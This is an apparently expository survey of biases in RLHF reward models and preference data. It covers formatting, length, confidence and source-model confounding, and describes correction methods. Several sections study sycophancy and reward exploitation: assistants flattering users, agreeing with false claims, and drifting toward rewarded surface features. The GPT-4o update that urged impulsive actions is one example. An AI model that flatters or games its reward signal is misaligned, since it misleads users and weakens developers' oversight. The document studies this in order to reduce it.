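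GPT-4o wrote almost all of the answers. For mathematics and coding, Liu and colleagues sampled it repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong solution. For general chat, they got it to insert factual errors into its own answers, which people then checked. The exception is a set of 284 harmful requests, where the right answer is GPT-4o's refusal and the wrong one comes from an uncensored Llama model. In the other four fifths of the benchmark, recognising the source model gives a reward model no advantage.

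The differences can be very small. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version with the same mistake got 4.66.

The table compares two of the best reward models of 2024 with small ones from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026). Miao and colleagues trained theirs on about 40,500 human-labeled pairs and tested a new way of combining a reward model's readings of individual words into one score.

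| Reward model | Reported | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard design | 2026 | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge | 2026 | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, standard design | 2026 | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
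| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge | 2026 | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 |

All these reward models lose a lot of accuracy when the wrong answer has the richer style, and the 2026 models lose more than the two from 2024. For Phi-3.5-mini, the new design raised the average by 1.8 points but lowered accuracy on hard comparisons by 13.6 points. The average counts all three kinds of comparison equally, so a reward model can raise its average by relying more on style.

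The fall from easy to hard also reflects differences in content, not just style. The short versions are summaries, and in the chat questions they average 40 tokens, compared with more than 350 for the detailed ones. A detailed wrong answer therefore usually contains more true statements than a short right one, despite its error. Comparing plain and formatted versions of the detailed answers is a cleaner test of style, because the formatting is supposed to be the only difference.

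Liu and colleagues also scored reward models trained on 60,000 pairs from different datasets. The one trained on HH-RLHF, which consists mostly of same-model pairs, averaged 60.1%, and the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which are all cross-model, averaged 52.2%. This difference is consistent with reward models learning more about style from cross-model data. But the two datasets also differ in their judges and questions, and a lower average could reflect a general lack of accuracy rather than a reliance on style.

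Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* took correct answers to school mathematics problems, had a Llama model expand them from about 170 words to 480, and compared both versions with the same wrong answer. An older reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several Skywork and Allen AI reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was long than when it was short. Correcting for length can therefore teach a reward model to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

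### Flattery in preference data

Researchers usually call flattery sycophancy, a term that covers several behaviors, including praising the user, offering sympathy and agreeing with a false claim. A test for one of these may provide little evidence about the others.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts influential early evidence from Sharma and colleagues, who found in 2023 that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred in HH-RLHF. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

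In most HH-RLHF pairs, the same Anthropic model wrote both answers. Differences in strength between models therefore can't explain most of what Sharma and colleagues found, unless their sample came largely from the small online split.

A much larger study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, allows a comparison with cross-model data. They used Gemini 3 Flash to grade answers from three datasets on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and to judge whether the claim deserved agreement. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures and leave out ties.

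| Dataset | Source models in a pair | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable answer | Win rate when only one answer agreed inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Mostly same | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | Different | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | Same | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% | 50% |

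Agreeable answers won as often in HH-RLHF, where one model wrote both answers, as on Chatbot Arena, so judges can reward agreement even when models aren't mixed. In Community Alignment, where one model also wrote both answers, agreeable answers had almost no advantage. Who judges the answers and what users ask about therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether models are mixed.

This comparison is imprecise. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the grading instead, the gap between the share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable and the share where it was less agreeable was larger on Chatbot Arena (10.2 percentage points) than in HH-RLHF (7.1). The three AI graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried agreed with one another only 54–61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were tied. The researchers also didn't adjust for length or source model.

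Much of this agreement is harmless. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the gap was above 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, which a good answer should agree with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people like to be flattered. They add that a reward model could still learn from these cases to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

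The datasets differ much more on mistaken claims about morals or relationships, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Between-model confounding could contribute to the Arena figure. A simpler explanation is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages and may not like being told they are wrong.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice, about two thirds of them from PRISM and the rest from UltraFeedback and LMSYS data. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. These results pool answers from many models, so they could partly reflect the style of the stronger models.

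### What makes an assistant flatter

Another way to test a reward for agreement is to edit the question instead of the answer. *One Bias After Another* took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 23.7% of cases at best and 63.3% at worst. The candidate answers were the same with and without the suggestion, so their source can't explain the change.

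The researchers tried to remove this bias by deleting a single direction from the reward models' internal representations. This didn't solve the problem, because it made the models less likely to agree with users who were right as well as users who were wrong.

Training can amplify even a small reward for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the direction of the change depends on the gap between the average reward of answers that endorse the user's belief and that of answers that don't, among the starting model's own answers. For the training objective described earlier, a first approximation of the change in the share of agreeing answers is

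a(1 − a) × gap / β

where a is the share before training. If 20% of answers agree, the gap is 0.5 points and β is 1, the share rises by about 8 percentage points. It makes no difference whether the gap came from judges' tastes or from a confounded dataset.

The best-known failure in a deployed assistant seems to have involved a different kind of feedback. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later explained, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,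 and that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing answers from two models. Ratings collected from several models could still be confounded if users of a better model gave more thumbs-ups and that model also flattered more. But the ratings would reward flattery anyway if users liked being flattered, and OpenAI's explanation is closer to this. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the new model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well in A/B tests.

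Rewards can favour flattery even without human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge's scores to train a small Llama model under two sets of instructions, one emphasising values such as supportiveness and empathy and the other playing them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the first set. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

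### Confidence

People seem to reward confidence for its own sake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that human raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. Raters missed more errors in assertive text both when researchers manipulated assertiveness and when they only measured it, so this effect doesn't depend on assertive answers coming from better models.

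Reward models also prefer unhedged answers in edited pairs. *One Bias After Another* compared plain answers with copies that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", a much more limited edit than having a language model rewrite the answer. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

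The researchers also appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer high confidence on questions it gets right and low confidence on those it gets wrong. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness ranged from 0.00 to 0.35.

Removing one direction from the reward models' internal representations worked better for hedging than for agreement. The models still scored direct answers higher when they could identify the correct answer, but now scored hedged answers higher when they couldn't. Their average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* stayed at 70.1%. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the reward for confidence without finding out where it came from.

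But training against such a reward model doesn't necessarily produce an overconfident assistant. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty, then asked it trivia questions and how confident it was in each answer.

| | Before training | No length penalty | Strong length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 170 |
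| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Calibration error measures the typical distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It hardly changed without the length penalty, although the training was fairly short, but rose sharply with it. Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedging takes up words, so a length penalty pushes the assistant towards the confident statements that reward models score highly.

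Most of the damage came from accuracy, which fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4. The researchers didn't test directly whether the reward for confidence caused the change. The result still matters for anyone who corrects a reward for length alone, because training may then exploit another feature the correction left in place.

Overconfidence also arises without preference data. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models with rewards based on whether an answer was correct. The models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, because high confidence in a wrong answer then carried no extra penalty. Rewards that also scored how well the stated confidence matched the outcome made the models well calibrated. An assistant's overconfidence is therefore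 weak evidence that its preference data are confounded, or even that its judges preferred confidence.

### Does pooling inflate these rewards?

It is well documented that judges reward flattery and confidence, but not that pooling inflates those rewards. None of these studies estimates either feature's effect on winning with and without a coefficient for each source model, as Zilinskas and colleagues did for bold text. HH-RLHF shows that judges can reward agreement and penalise uncertainty when models are rarely mixed, but it doesn't show how much mixing would add to those effects.

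Pooling answers from different models could add a lot to the apparent preference for agreement. Suppose judges don't care whether an answer agrees with the user. One model leads another by 0.5 log-odds and agrees in 60% of its answers, while the weaker model agrees in 40%. When only one answer agrees, it wins 55% of the time, not far below the 59% win rate of more agreeable answers on Chatbot Arena. If these rates of agreement were swapped, the agreeing answer would win only 45% of the time, and pooling would hide some of any real preference for agreement.

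Language models differ enough in how often they agree when they shouldn't for this to matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt an assistant into such agreement. When the messages had medium stakes and no added context, Claude 4.6 Opus gave in 0.2% of the time, GPT-4o 28.5%, the smaller GPT-4o mini 42.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.5%. Rates in ordinary conversations would be lower, but the rates here have no simple relationship with how strong the models are. Pooling could therefore inflate the reward for agreement in some match-ups and reduce it in others. This may be one reason why sycophancy was not associated with winning in Liu's pooled analysis of Chatbot Arena and had little influence in Verhoeven and colleagues' audit.

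An analyst could use the Chatbot Arena votes to reduce this uncertainty by grading each answer for agreement and hedging, then fitting the regression with and without model coefficients. The analysis should separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with mistaken ones, because stronger models may be better at identifying when a user is right. Otherwise, a reward for justified agreement could look like a reward for flattery, even after adjusting for the source model.

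## Training experiments with mixed and single sources

Votes can show how much pooling inflates an association, but not what an assistant learns from the pooled data. To test this more directly, researchers keep the prompts and training method fixed, change which models wrote the answers, and compare the resulting assistants.

### Seven kinds of safety data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples each, half of them about safety. They then built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, using a different method to create the pairs in each, and trained each model on each dataset with DPO.

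In the safety test, every trained model received 100 requests for harmful help, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst grade, which means full compliance.

| Winning and losing answers | What decides the winner | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset, model's own answer | The source | 0.64 | 0.57 |
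| GPT-4o's answer, model's own answer | The source | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Larger model's answer, model's own answer | The source | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Original pairs from the dataset | Human annotators | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | A reward model | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Best and worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | A reward model | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | A reward model | 0.16 | 0.14 |

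Training on the model's own answers gave the lowest compliance for all six models. The order was similar when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF.

The choice of data had little effect on average scores on general benchmarks. In separate runs on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five benchmarks varied by at most two percentage points. These averages can hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. With GPT-4o's answers as winners, one Mistral model scored 0.37 on the knowledge test MMLU and 0.50 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. With its own answers as winners, it scored 0.43 and 0.39, but its five-benchmark average was 0.50 in both cases.

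The three worst datasets differ from the others in more than their sources. Nobody compared the two answers in these pairs, so the model's own answer lost even when it was a proper refusal and the other answer was not. DPO then made that refusal less likely. The first and fourth rows of the table suggest that this matters a lot. Both use the dataset's human-chosen answers as winners, but replacing the original losing answers with the model's own raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 0.27 to 0.64.

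The last three rows are a better test of mixing, since a reward model picked the winner in all of them. Here the average rose from 0.14 with one source to 0.22 or 0.28 with several. With only 100 requests per model, some of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but the single-source version did better than both mixed ones every time. On a cruder measure, which only checks for stock refusal phrases, the 11-model versions did better, with 36% of their answers containing no such phrase, compared with 54% for the single-source models. Mixed data may have taught models to use refusal phrases more reliably than it taught them to refuse.

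Wang and colleagues think the assistants learned superficial differences between winning and losing answers. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but the scores for winning and losing answers overlapped when both came from the trained model. DPO's training loss also fell to nearly zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but fell much more slowly on the single-source pairs.

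In the GPT-4o pairs, the source determines the label, so this result confirms that a simple classifier can recognise the source. It doesn't prove that easy recognition caused the unsafe behaviour. Across all the datasets, compliance was lowest when winners and losers were moderately easy to separate, but the datasets where they were easiest to separate were also the ones in which nobody had compared the answers.

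The researchers then tried to remove the superficial differences from the first dataset in the table. The starting compliance rate of 0.51 matches their result for Llama-2-7B.

- **Length.** Matching the average lengths of winning and losing answers left compliance at 0.49.
- **Format.** Deleting list symbols, speaker labels and stray markers raised it to 0.60.
- **Relevance.** Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 rated both answers equally relevant gave 0.53.

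None of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce. The main problem also remained, because the source still decided every winner. An answer contains many other clues to its source, so removing one kind does little to stop the assistant from relying on the rest.

### Mixing, labels and the model's own answers

Single-source data may instead have succeeded because the source was the trained model itself, so the pairs compared answers it was already likely to write. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained two multilingual models with DPO and found that the gains required the models' own answers. Answers from elsewhere reduced the benefit. Wang and colleagues have no dataset in which both answers come from one other model, which would separate this explanation from the effect of mixing.

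Huang and Goyal (2025) make that comparison for general chat in *DCRM*. They used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and labeled the pairs with the reward model ArmoRM, except where a fixed rule always labeled the stronger model's response as the winner. The table shows the trained assistants' length-adjusted win rates against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Training pairs | What decides the winner | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2B |
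|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.6% | 16.1% |
| The trained model's own answers | Reward model | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| One other model's answers | Reward model | 15.5% or 15.9% | 23.0% or 25.5% |
| One answer from each of two other models | Reward model | 14.1% | 22.4% |
| Widest score gap between several answers from each of the two | Reward model | 16.2% | 24.4% |
| One answer from each of the two | The source | 13.3% | 16.8% |

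The third row gives separate figures for the two outside models that the later rows combine. Llama-2 gained almost ten points from its own answers but only about three from another model's. Pooling can't explain this gap, because both kinds of data consist of same-model pairs. The rival explanation probably accounts for much of it. Not every model did better with its own answers, as a third assistant, Llama-3.2-1B, did slightly better with answers from a larger Gemma model (24.6%) than with its own (22.8%).

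Mixing two sources lowered scores by nearly two points compared with the average of the single-source runs. But each single-source pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers, while the simplest mixed pairs had only one answer from each model. When Huang and Goyal chose the mixed pairs from a larger pool too, the difference disappeared.

Training worked worse when the stronger model's response was always labelled the winner. ArmoRM had scored that response higher in about 70% of the pairs used for Llama-2, so this fixed rule reversed roughly 30% of the labels. GPT-4o mini listed the three most prominent differences between the assistant's answers before and after training. With the fixed rule, 19% of these differences were improvements in qualities such as correctness or helpfulness, compared with 29% when ArmoRM labelled the same mixed pairs and 29–30% with a single source. Accuracy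 on school mathematics problems fell from 23.3% to 18.6% with the fixed rule and to 22.2% with ArmoRM's labels.

Llama-2 also picked up the stronger model's style when trained with the fixed rule. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in its answers, five were parts of emojis, and most of the others produced bold text or bullet points. The same symbols were more common in the winning training answers than in the losing ones. This is direct evidence that an assistant can pick up a source model's style from cross-model pairs, though Huang and Goyal don't report the same count for the pairs that ArmoRM labelled.

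*InCo-DPO* (2025) also reports weaker results when an outside model's answer was always labeled as better than the trained model's own. But labels based on the source can still help. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems were always labeled as better than a 3-billion-parameter model's. Training on these pairs improved reasoning, even though imitating the preferred answers alone made it worse. This fits the earlier finding that two models' answers differ in competence as well as style.

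Using a single source also doesn't correct the judge's preferences. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that repeatedly write answers, label them and train on the result. Over several rounds, the features that determined the assistants' preferences drifted further and further from those in the original human data. There was no second source model, so the drift came from feedback between the assistant and whatever labelled its answers.

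### How little imbalance a reward model needs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how many biased pairs it takes to make a reward model favor formatting. They started with about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed those containing the format under study. They then added a few edited pairs, in which the version with a list or bold text was always preferred to an otherwise identical version without it. They trained a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on 200 new edited pairs for each format.

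| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Chose the list | Chose bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88.0% |

A hundred pairs were enough to create a strong preference for lists. This was easy because the two versions in each pair had identical content and no remaining pair favored an answer without a list over one with a list. In ordinary cross-model pairs, better content can also explain a win, and formatted answers sometimes lose. The experiment therefore shows that a small imbalance can create a strong preference, but not that pooling usually has an effect this large.

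Imbalances in real preference data can be larger. In a set of 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, or about 1,500 more winners than losers. Part of that difference may reflect voters' preference for bold text, and part may reflect the strength of the models that use it. The Skywork preference data, which several reward models discussed earlier were trained on, contained an even simpler cue. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in one subset every losing answer contained a stray formatting token and no winning answer did. The RM-R1 researchers dropped the whole subset.

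Training an assistant then amplifies the bias. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DPO made a Llama assistant use more lists and bold text with every reward model tested, including the one trained without any biased pairs. The use of lists and bold text grew more when the reward model kept labelling the assistant's new answers during training than when it labelled one batch at the start.

Judges can introduce a bias toward bold text even when all the responses come from one source. ArmoRM, which labelled Huang and Goyal's pairs, chose the bold version in 98% of Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs. Single-source data labelled by ArmoRM would therefore also train an assistant to use bold text.

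### An intercept for each source model

As mentioned earlier, developers could also put coefficients like those that Zilinskas and colleagues fitted to votes into a reward model's training. If source model a wrote the winning answer y⁺ and source model b wrote the losing answer y⁻, the loss for the pair becomes

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + α_a − α_b ).

The intercepts α_a and α_b represent the two models' average advantages, and the developer discards them after training.

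No published experiment appears to have tested this loss on a reward model built from a language model. The main difficulty is that such a reward model can identify an answer's source and include the strong model's lead in its own rewards. If it adds a bonus c to every answer in the strong model's style, and α is the gap between the two models' intercepts, the data determine only the sum c + α.

A penalty can settle the split. If the developer penalises c² with weight λ_r and α² with weight λ_α, the cheapest way to account for a lead L is

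c = L × λ_α / (λ_r + λ_α).

With a lead of 1.5 and a penalty ten times heavier on the bonus, c is about 0.14 and the intercepts account for the rest of the lead. But a real reward model has no separate setting for a source bonus. The developer would have to find the bonus, perhaps by training a classifier to predict the source from the reward model's internal representations, and then penalise whatever the classifier uses.

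Another option is to fix the intercepts before training, using the models' win rates. In the flattery example, the strong model wins 78% of cross-model pairs, which corresponds to a lead of 1.28. With the intercepts fixed 1.28 apart, a reward model that detects both flattery and the source would learn the true effect of flattery, −0.40, and a source bonus of only 0.22.

Fixed intercepts can do harm when the reward model also recognises good content. Suppose judges care only about correctness, which adds 2 log-odds, and the strong model is correct 80% of the time and the weak one 50%. The strong model then has an average lead of 0.47 log-odds, all of it due to correctness. A reward model that detects both correctness and the source would still learn 2.0 for correctness, but would also subtract 0.47 from answers in the strong model's style. The intercepts should contain only the part of the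 lead that the reward model can't explain by content, and win rates don't show how large that part is.

*From Lists to Emojis* tests a related method that targets formatting instead of the source. Its reward model produces two scores, one for quality and one for a format such as bold text, and is trained so that their sum predicts the preferred response. An extra term in the loss pushes the correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting towards zero. The format score is no longer needed after training.

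The correction reduced how often the reward model chose bold text in edited pairs from 89% to 50.5%, and how often it chose lists from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed in most categories but rose from 85.1% to 89.7% on reasoning. Deleting every pair that contained the formats removed 57% of the data and reduced accuracy in all four categories.

These results suggest that a reward model can learn to keep an unwanted score separate if the loss penalises overlap. But the method removes nearly all of the reward for formatting, whatever its origin. On Compar:IA, a positive association with bold text remained after adjusting for the source model, so some of what this method removes may be a real preference. A source intercept is meant to preserve that part.

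### Reweighting and matching by source

Developers can also change how much each pair counts. In a match-up that the stronger model wins with frequency p, they can give its wins a weight of 1/(2p) and the weaker model's wins a weight of 1/(2(1 − p)). Each model's wins then make up half of the total weight, so recognising the source no longer helps to predict the winner.

In the flattery example, the strong model's 783 wins would each count as 0.64 pairs and the weak model's 217 wins as 2.30. On average, this gives the same coefficients as discarding the strong model's wins until both models have equal numbers of wins, but the weighted set is worth about 680 equally weighted pairs, compared with 434 after discarding. For a reward model that can recognise the source, reweighting has the same effect as fixing the intercepts from win rates, so it also penalises the strong model's style when that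 model deserved its lead.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tests balancing in a different setting, where language models choose between products from named sources. The researchers trained the models with DPO on pairs in which the better product always met more of the user's requirements. They varied only how often a certain invented source supplied the better product.

When the source supplied the better product in 80% of training pairs, the models learned to favour it, even between products that met the requirements equally well. At 20%, they learned to avoid it. At 50%, they chose it 49.4–51.0% of the time, about as often as before training. The models learned to favour or avoid the source even though the labels never depended on it and the models could read everything that did determine them, so visible quality did not prevent confounding by itself.

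This experiment is the closest to between-model confounding, and it supports balancing as a remedy. But a source's name is much easier to detect than a writing style, and the models learned to choose products rather than to score answers. The result may not carry over fully to a dataset where many small habits identify the source.

Some methods weight individual pairs without using their source. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each pair in the Skywork data would change a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, the benchmark that sets correctness against style. It then calculates a weight for every pair and retrains the reward model. This can reduce the influence of pairs that teach surface cues, but a lower reward for style would not show whether those cues came from stronger source models or from the judges' tastes.

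### Edited answers during training

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited pairs to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to lower rewards for jargon and vagueness. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead adds ties, which are pairs of answers that count as equally good. When tied answers differ in formatting, training pushes their scores together. The method picks the ties expected to reduce reliance on irrelevant features the most.

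*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers only to decide how much to trust each original pair. Before training, fixed rules make several plainer copies of the winning answer, for example by removing headings, repeated sentences or flattering phrases. The rules must leave enough of the wording intact and can't change numbers in mathematics or code. No language model rewrites the text, so the copies don't pick up the style of another source model.

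During training, the method compares the winner's lead over the losing answer before and after each edit. The pair's sensitivity s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the winner lose. The loss for the original pair then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing formatting changes the lead by 0.3 points on average and never reverses the result, the pair has a weight of 0.7. If the lead changes by more than 0.9 points, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. All pairs have equal weights for the first 5% of training steps. After that, the method updates the weights as the reward model changes.

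Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The table shows the models' accuracy on RM-Bench. In that benchmark's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the richer style.

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
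| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

The gain on hard comparisons came with almost no loss on easy ones, so the training did more than reverse which style the reward models scored higher. They still scored over 35 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's average fell to 66.4, below the standard result. Training on the edited pairs as additional examples gave averages of 71.8 to 72.6, which was also worse than using them only to set weights.

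DynaCF never uses the identity of the source model. It gives a pair less weight when the current reward model relies on surface features to score the winner, whether that reliance came from pooled data, the judges or the base model. The improvement therefore shows that developers can reduce a reward for style without knowing its cause, but not how much of that reward was due to pooling.

### When a correction moves the reward

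Correcting one feature can also increase another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In their experiment, described earlier, a length penalty of up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens made a Llama assistant slightly more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. They did four training runs at each setting. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

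A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence. Confident answers tend to be shorter because hedging adds words, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.4 in the assistant's answers. If both are normally distributed and β is 1, training shifts each feature by its own reward plus the correlation times the other feature's reward.

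| Reward for length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.8 | 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.1 |
| 0 | 0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.5 − 0.4 × 0 = +0.5 |

Removing the reward for length makes the shift towards confidence five times as large, although the reward for confidence stays the same. The push towards longer answers had limited this shift.

Length may be connected to sycophancy in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, with adjustment for the source model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour such endorsements, though the penalty in the training experiment had no clear effect on sycophancy.

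One correction for length worked in pooled data but failed among answers to the same prompt. The method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that trend. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length in five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five ended up with a negative correlation, and in three of these it was stronger than the original. An assistant in training is rewarded for differences between answers to the same prompt, so these four reward models would now push it towards shorter answers.

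None of these experiments compared mixed and single sources, so they don't show that pooling causes substitution. They are still relevant to correcting for pooling, because if pooled data have inflated the rewards for length, bold text and confidence together, removing only the reward for length can increase the assistant's use of the other two. A source intercept would adjust for all the features that separate the models, but it would leave the judges' own preferences in the reward, and training could still exploit those.

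Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, because the outcome also depends on which assistant the developer trains. They recommend using the corrected reward on at least two different assistants, either in a short training run or to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published correction studies they reviewed reported enough of this evidence to rule out substitution.
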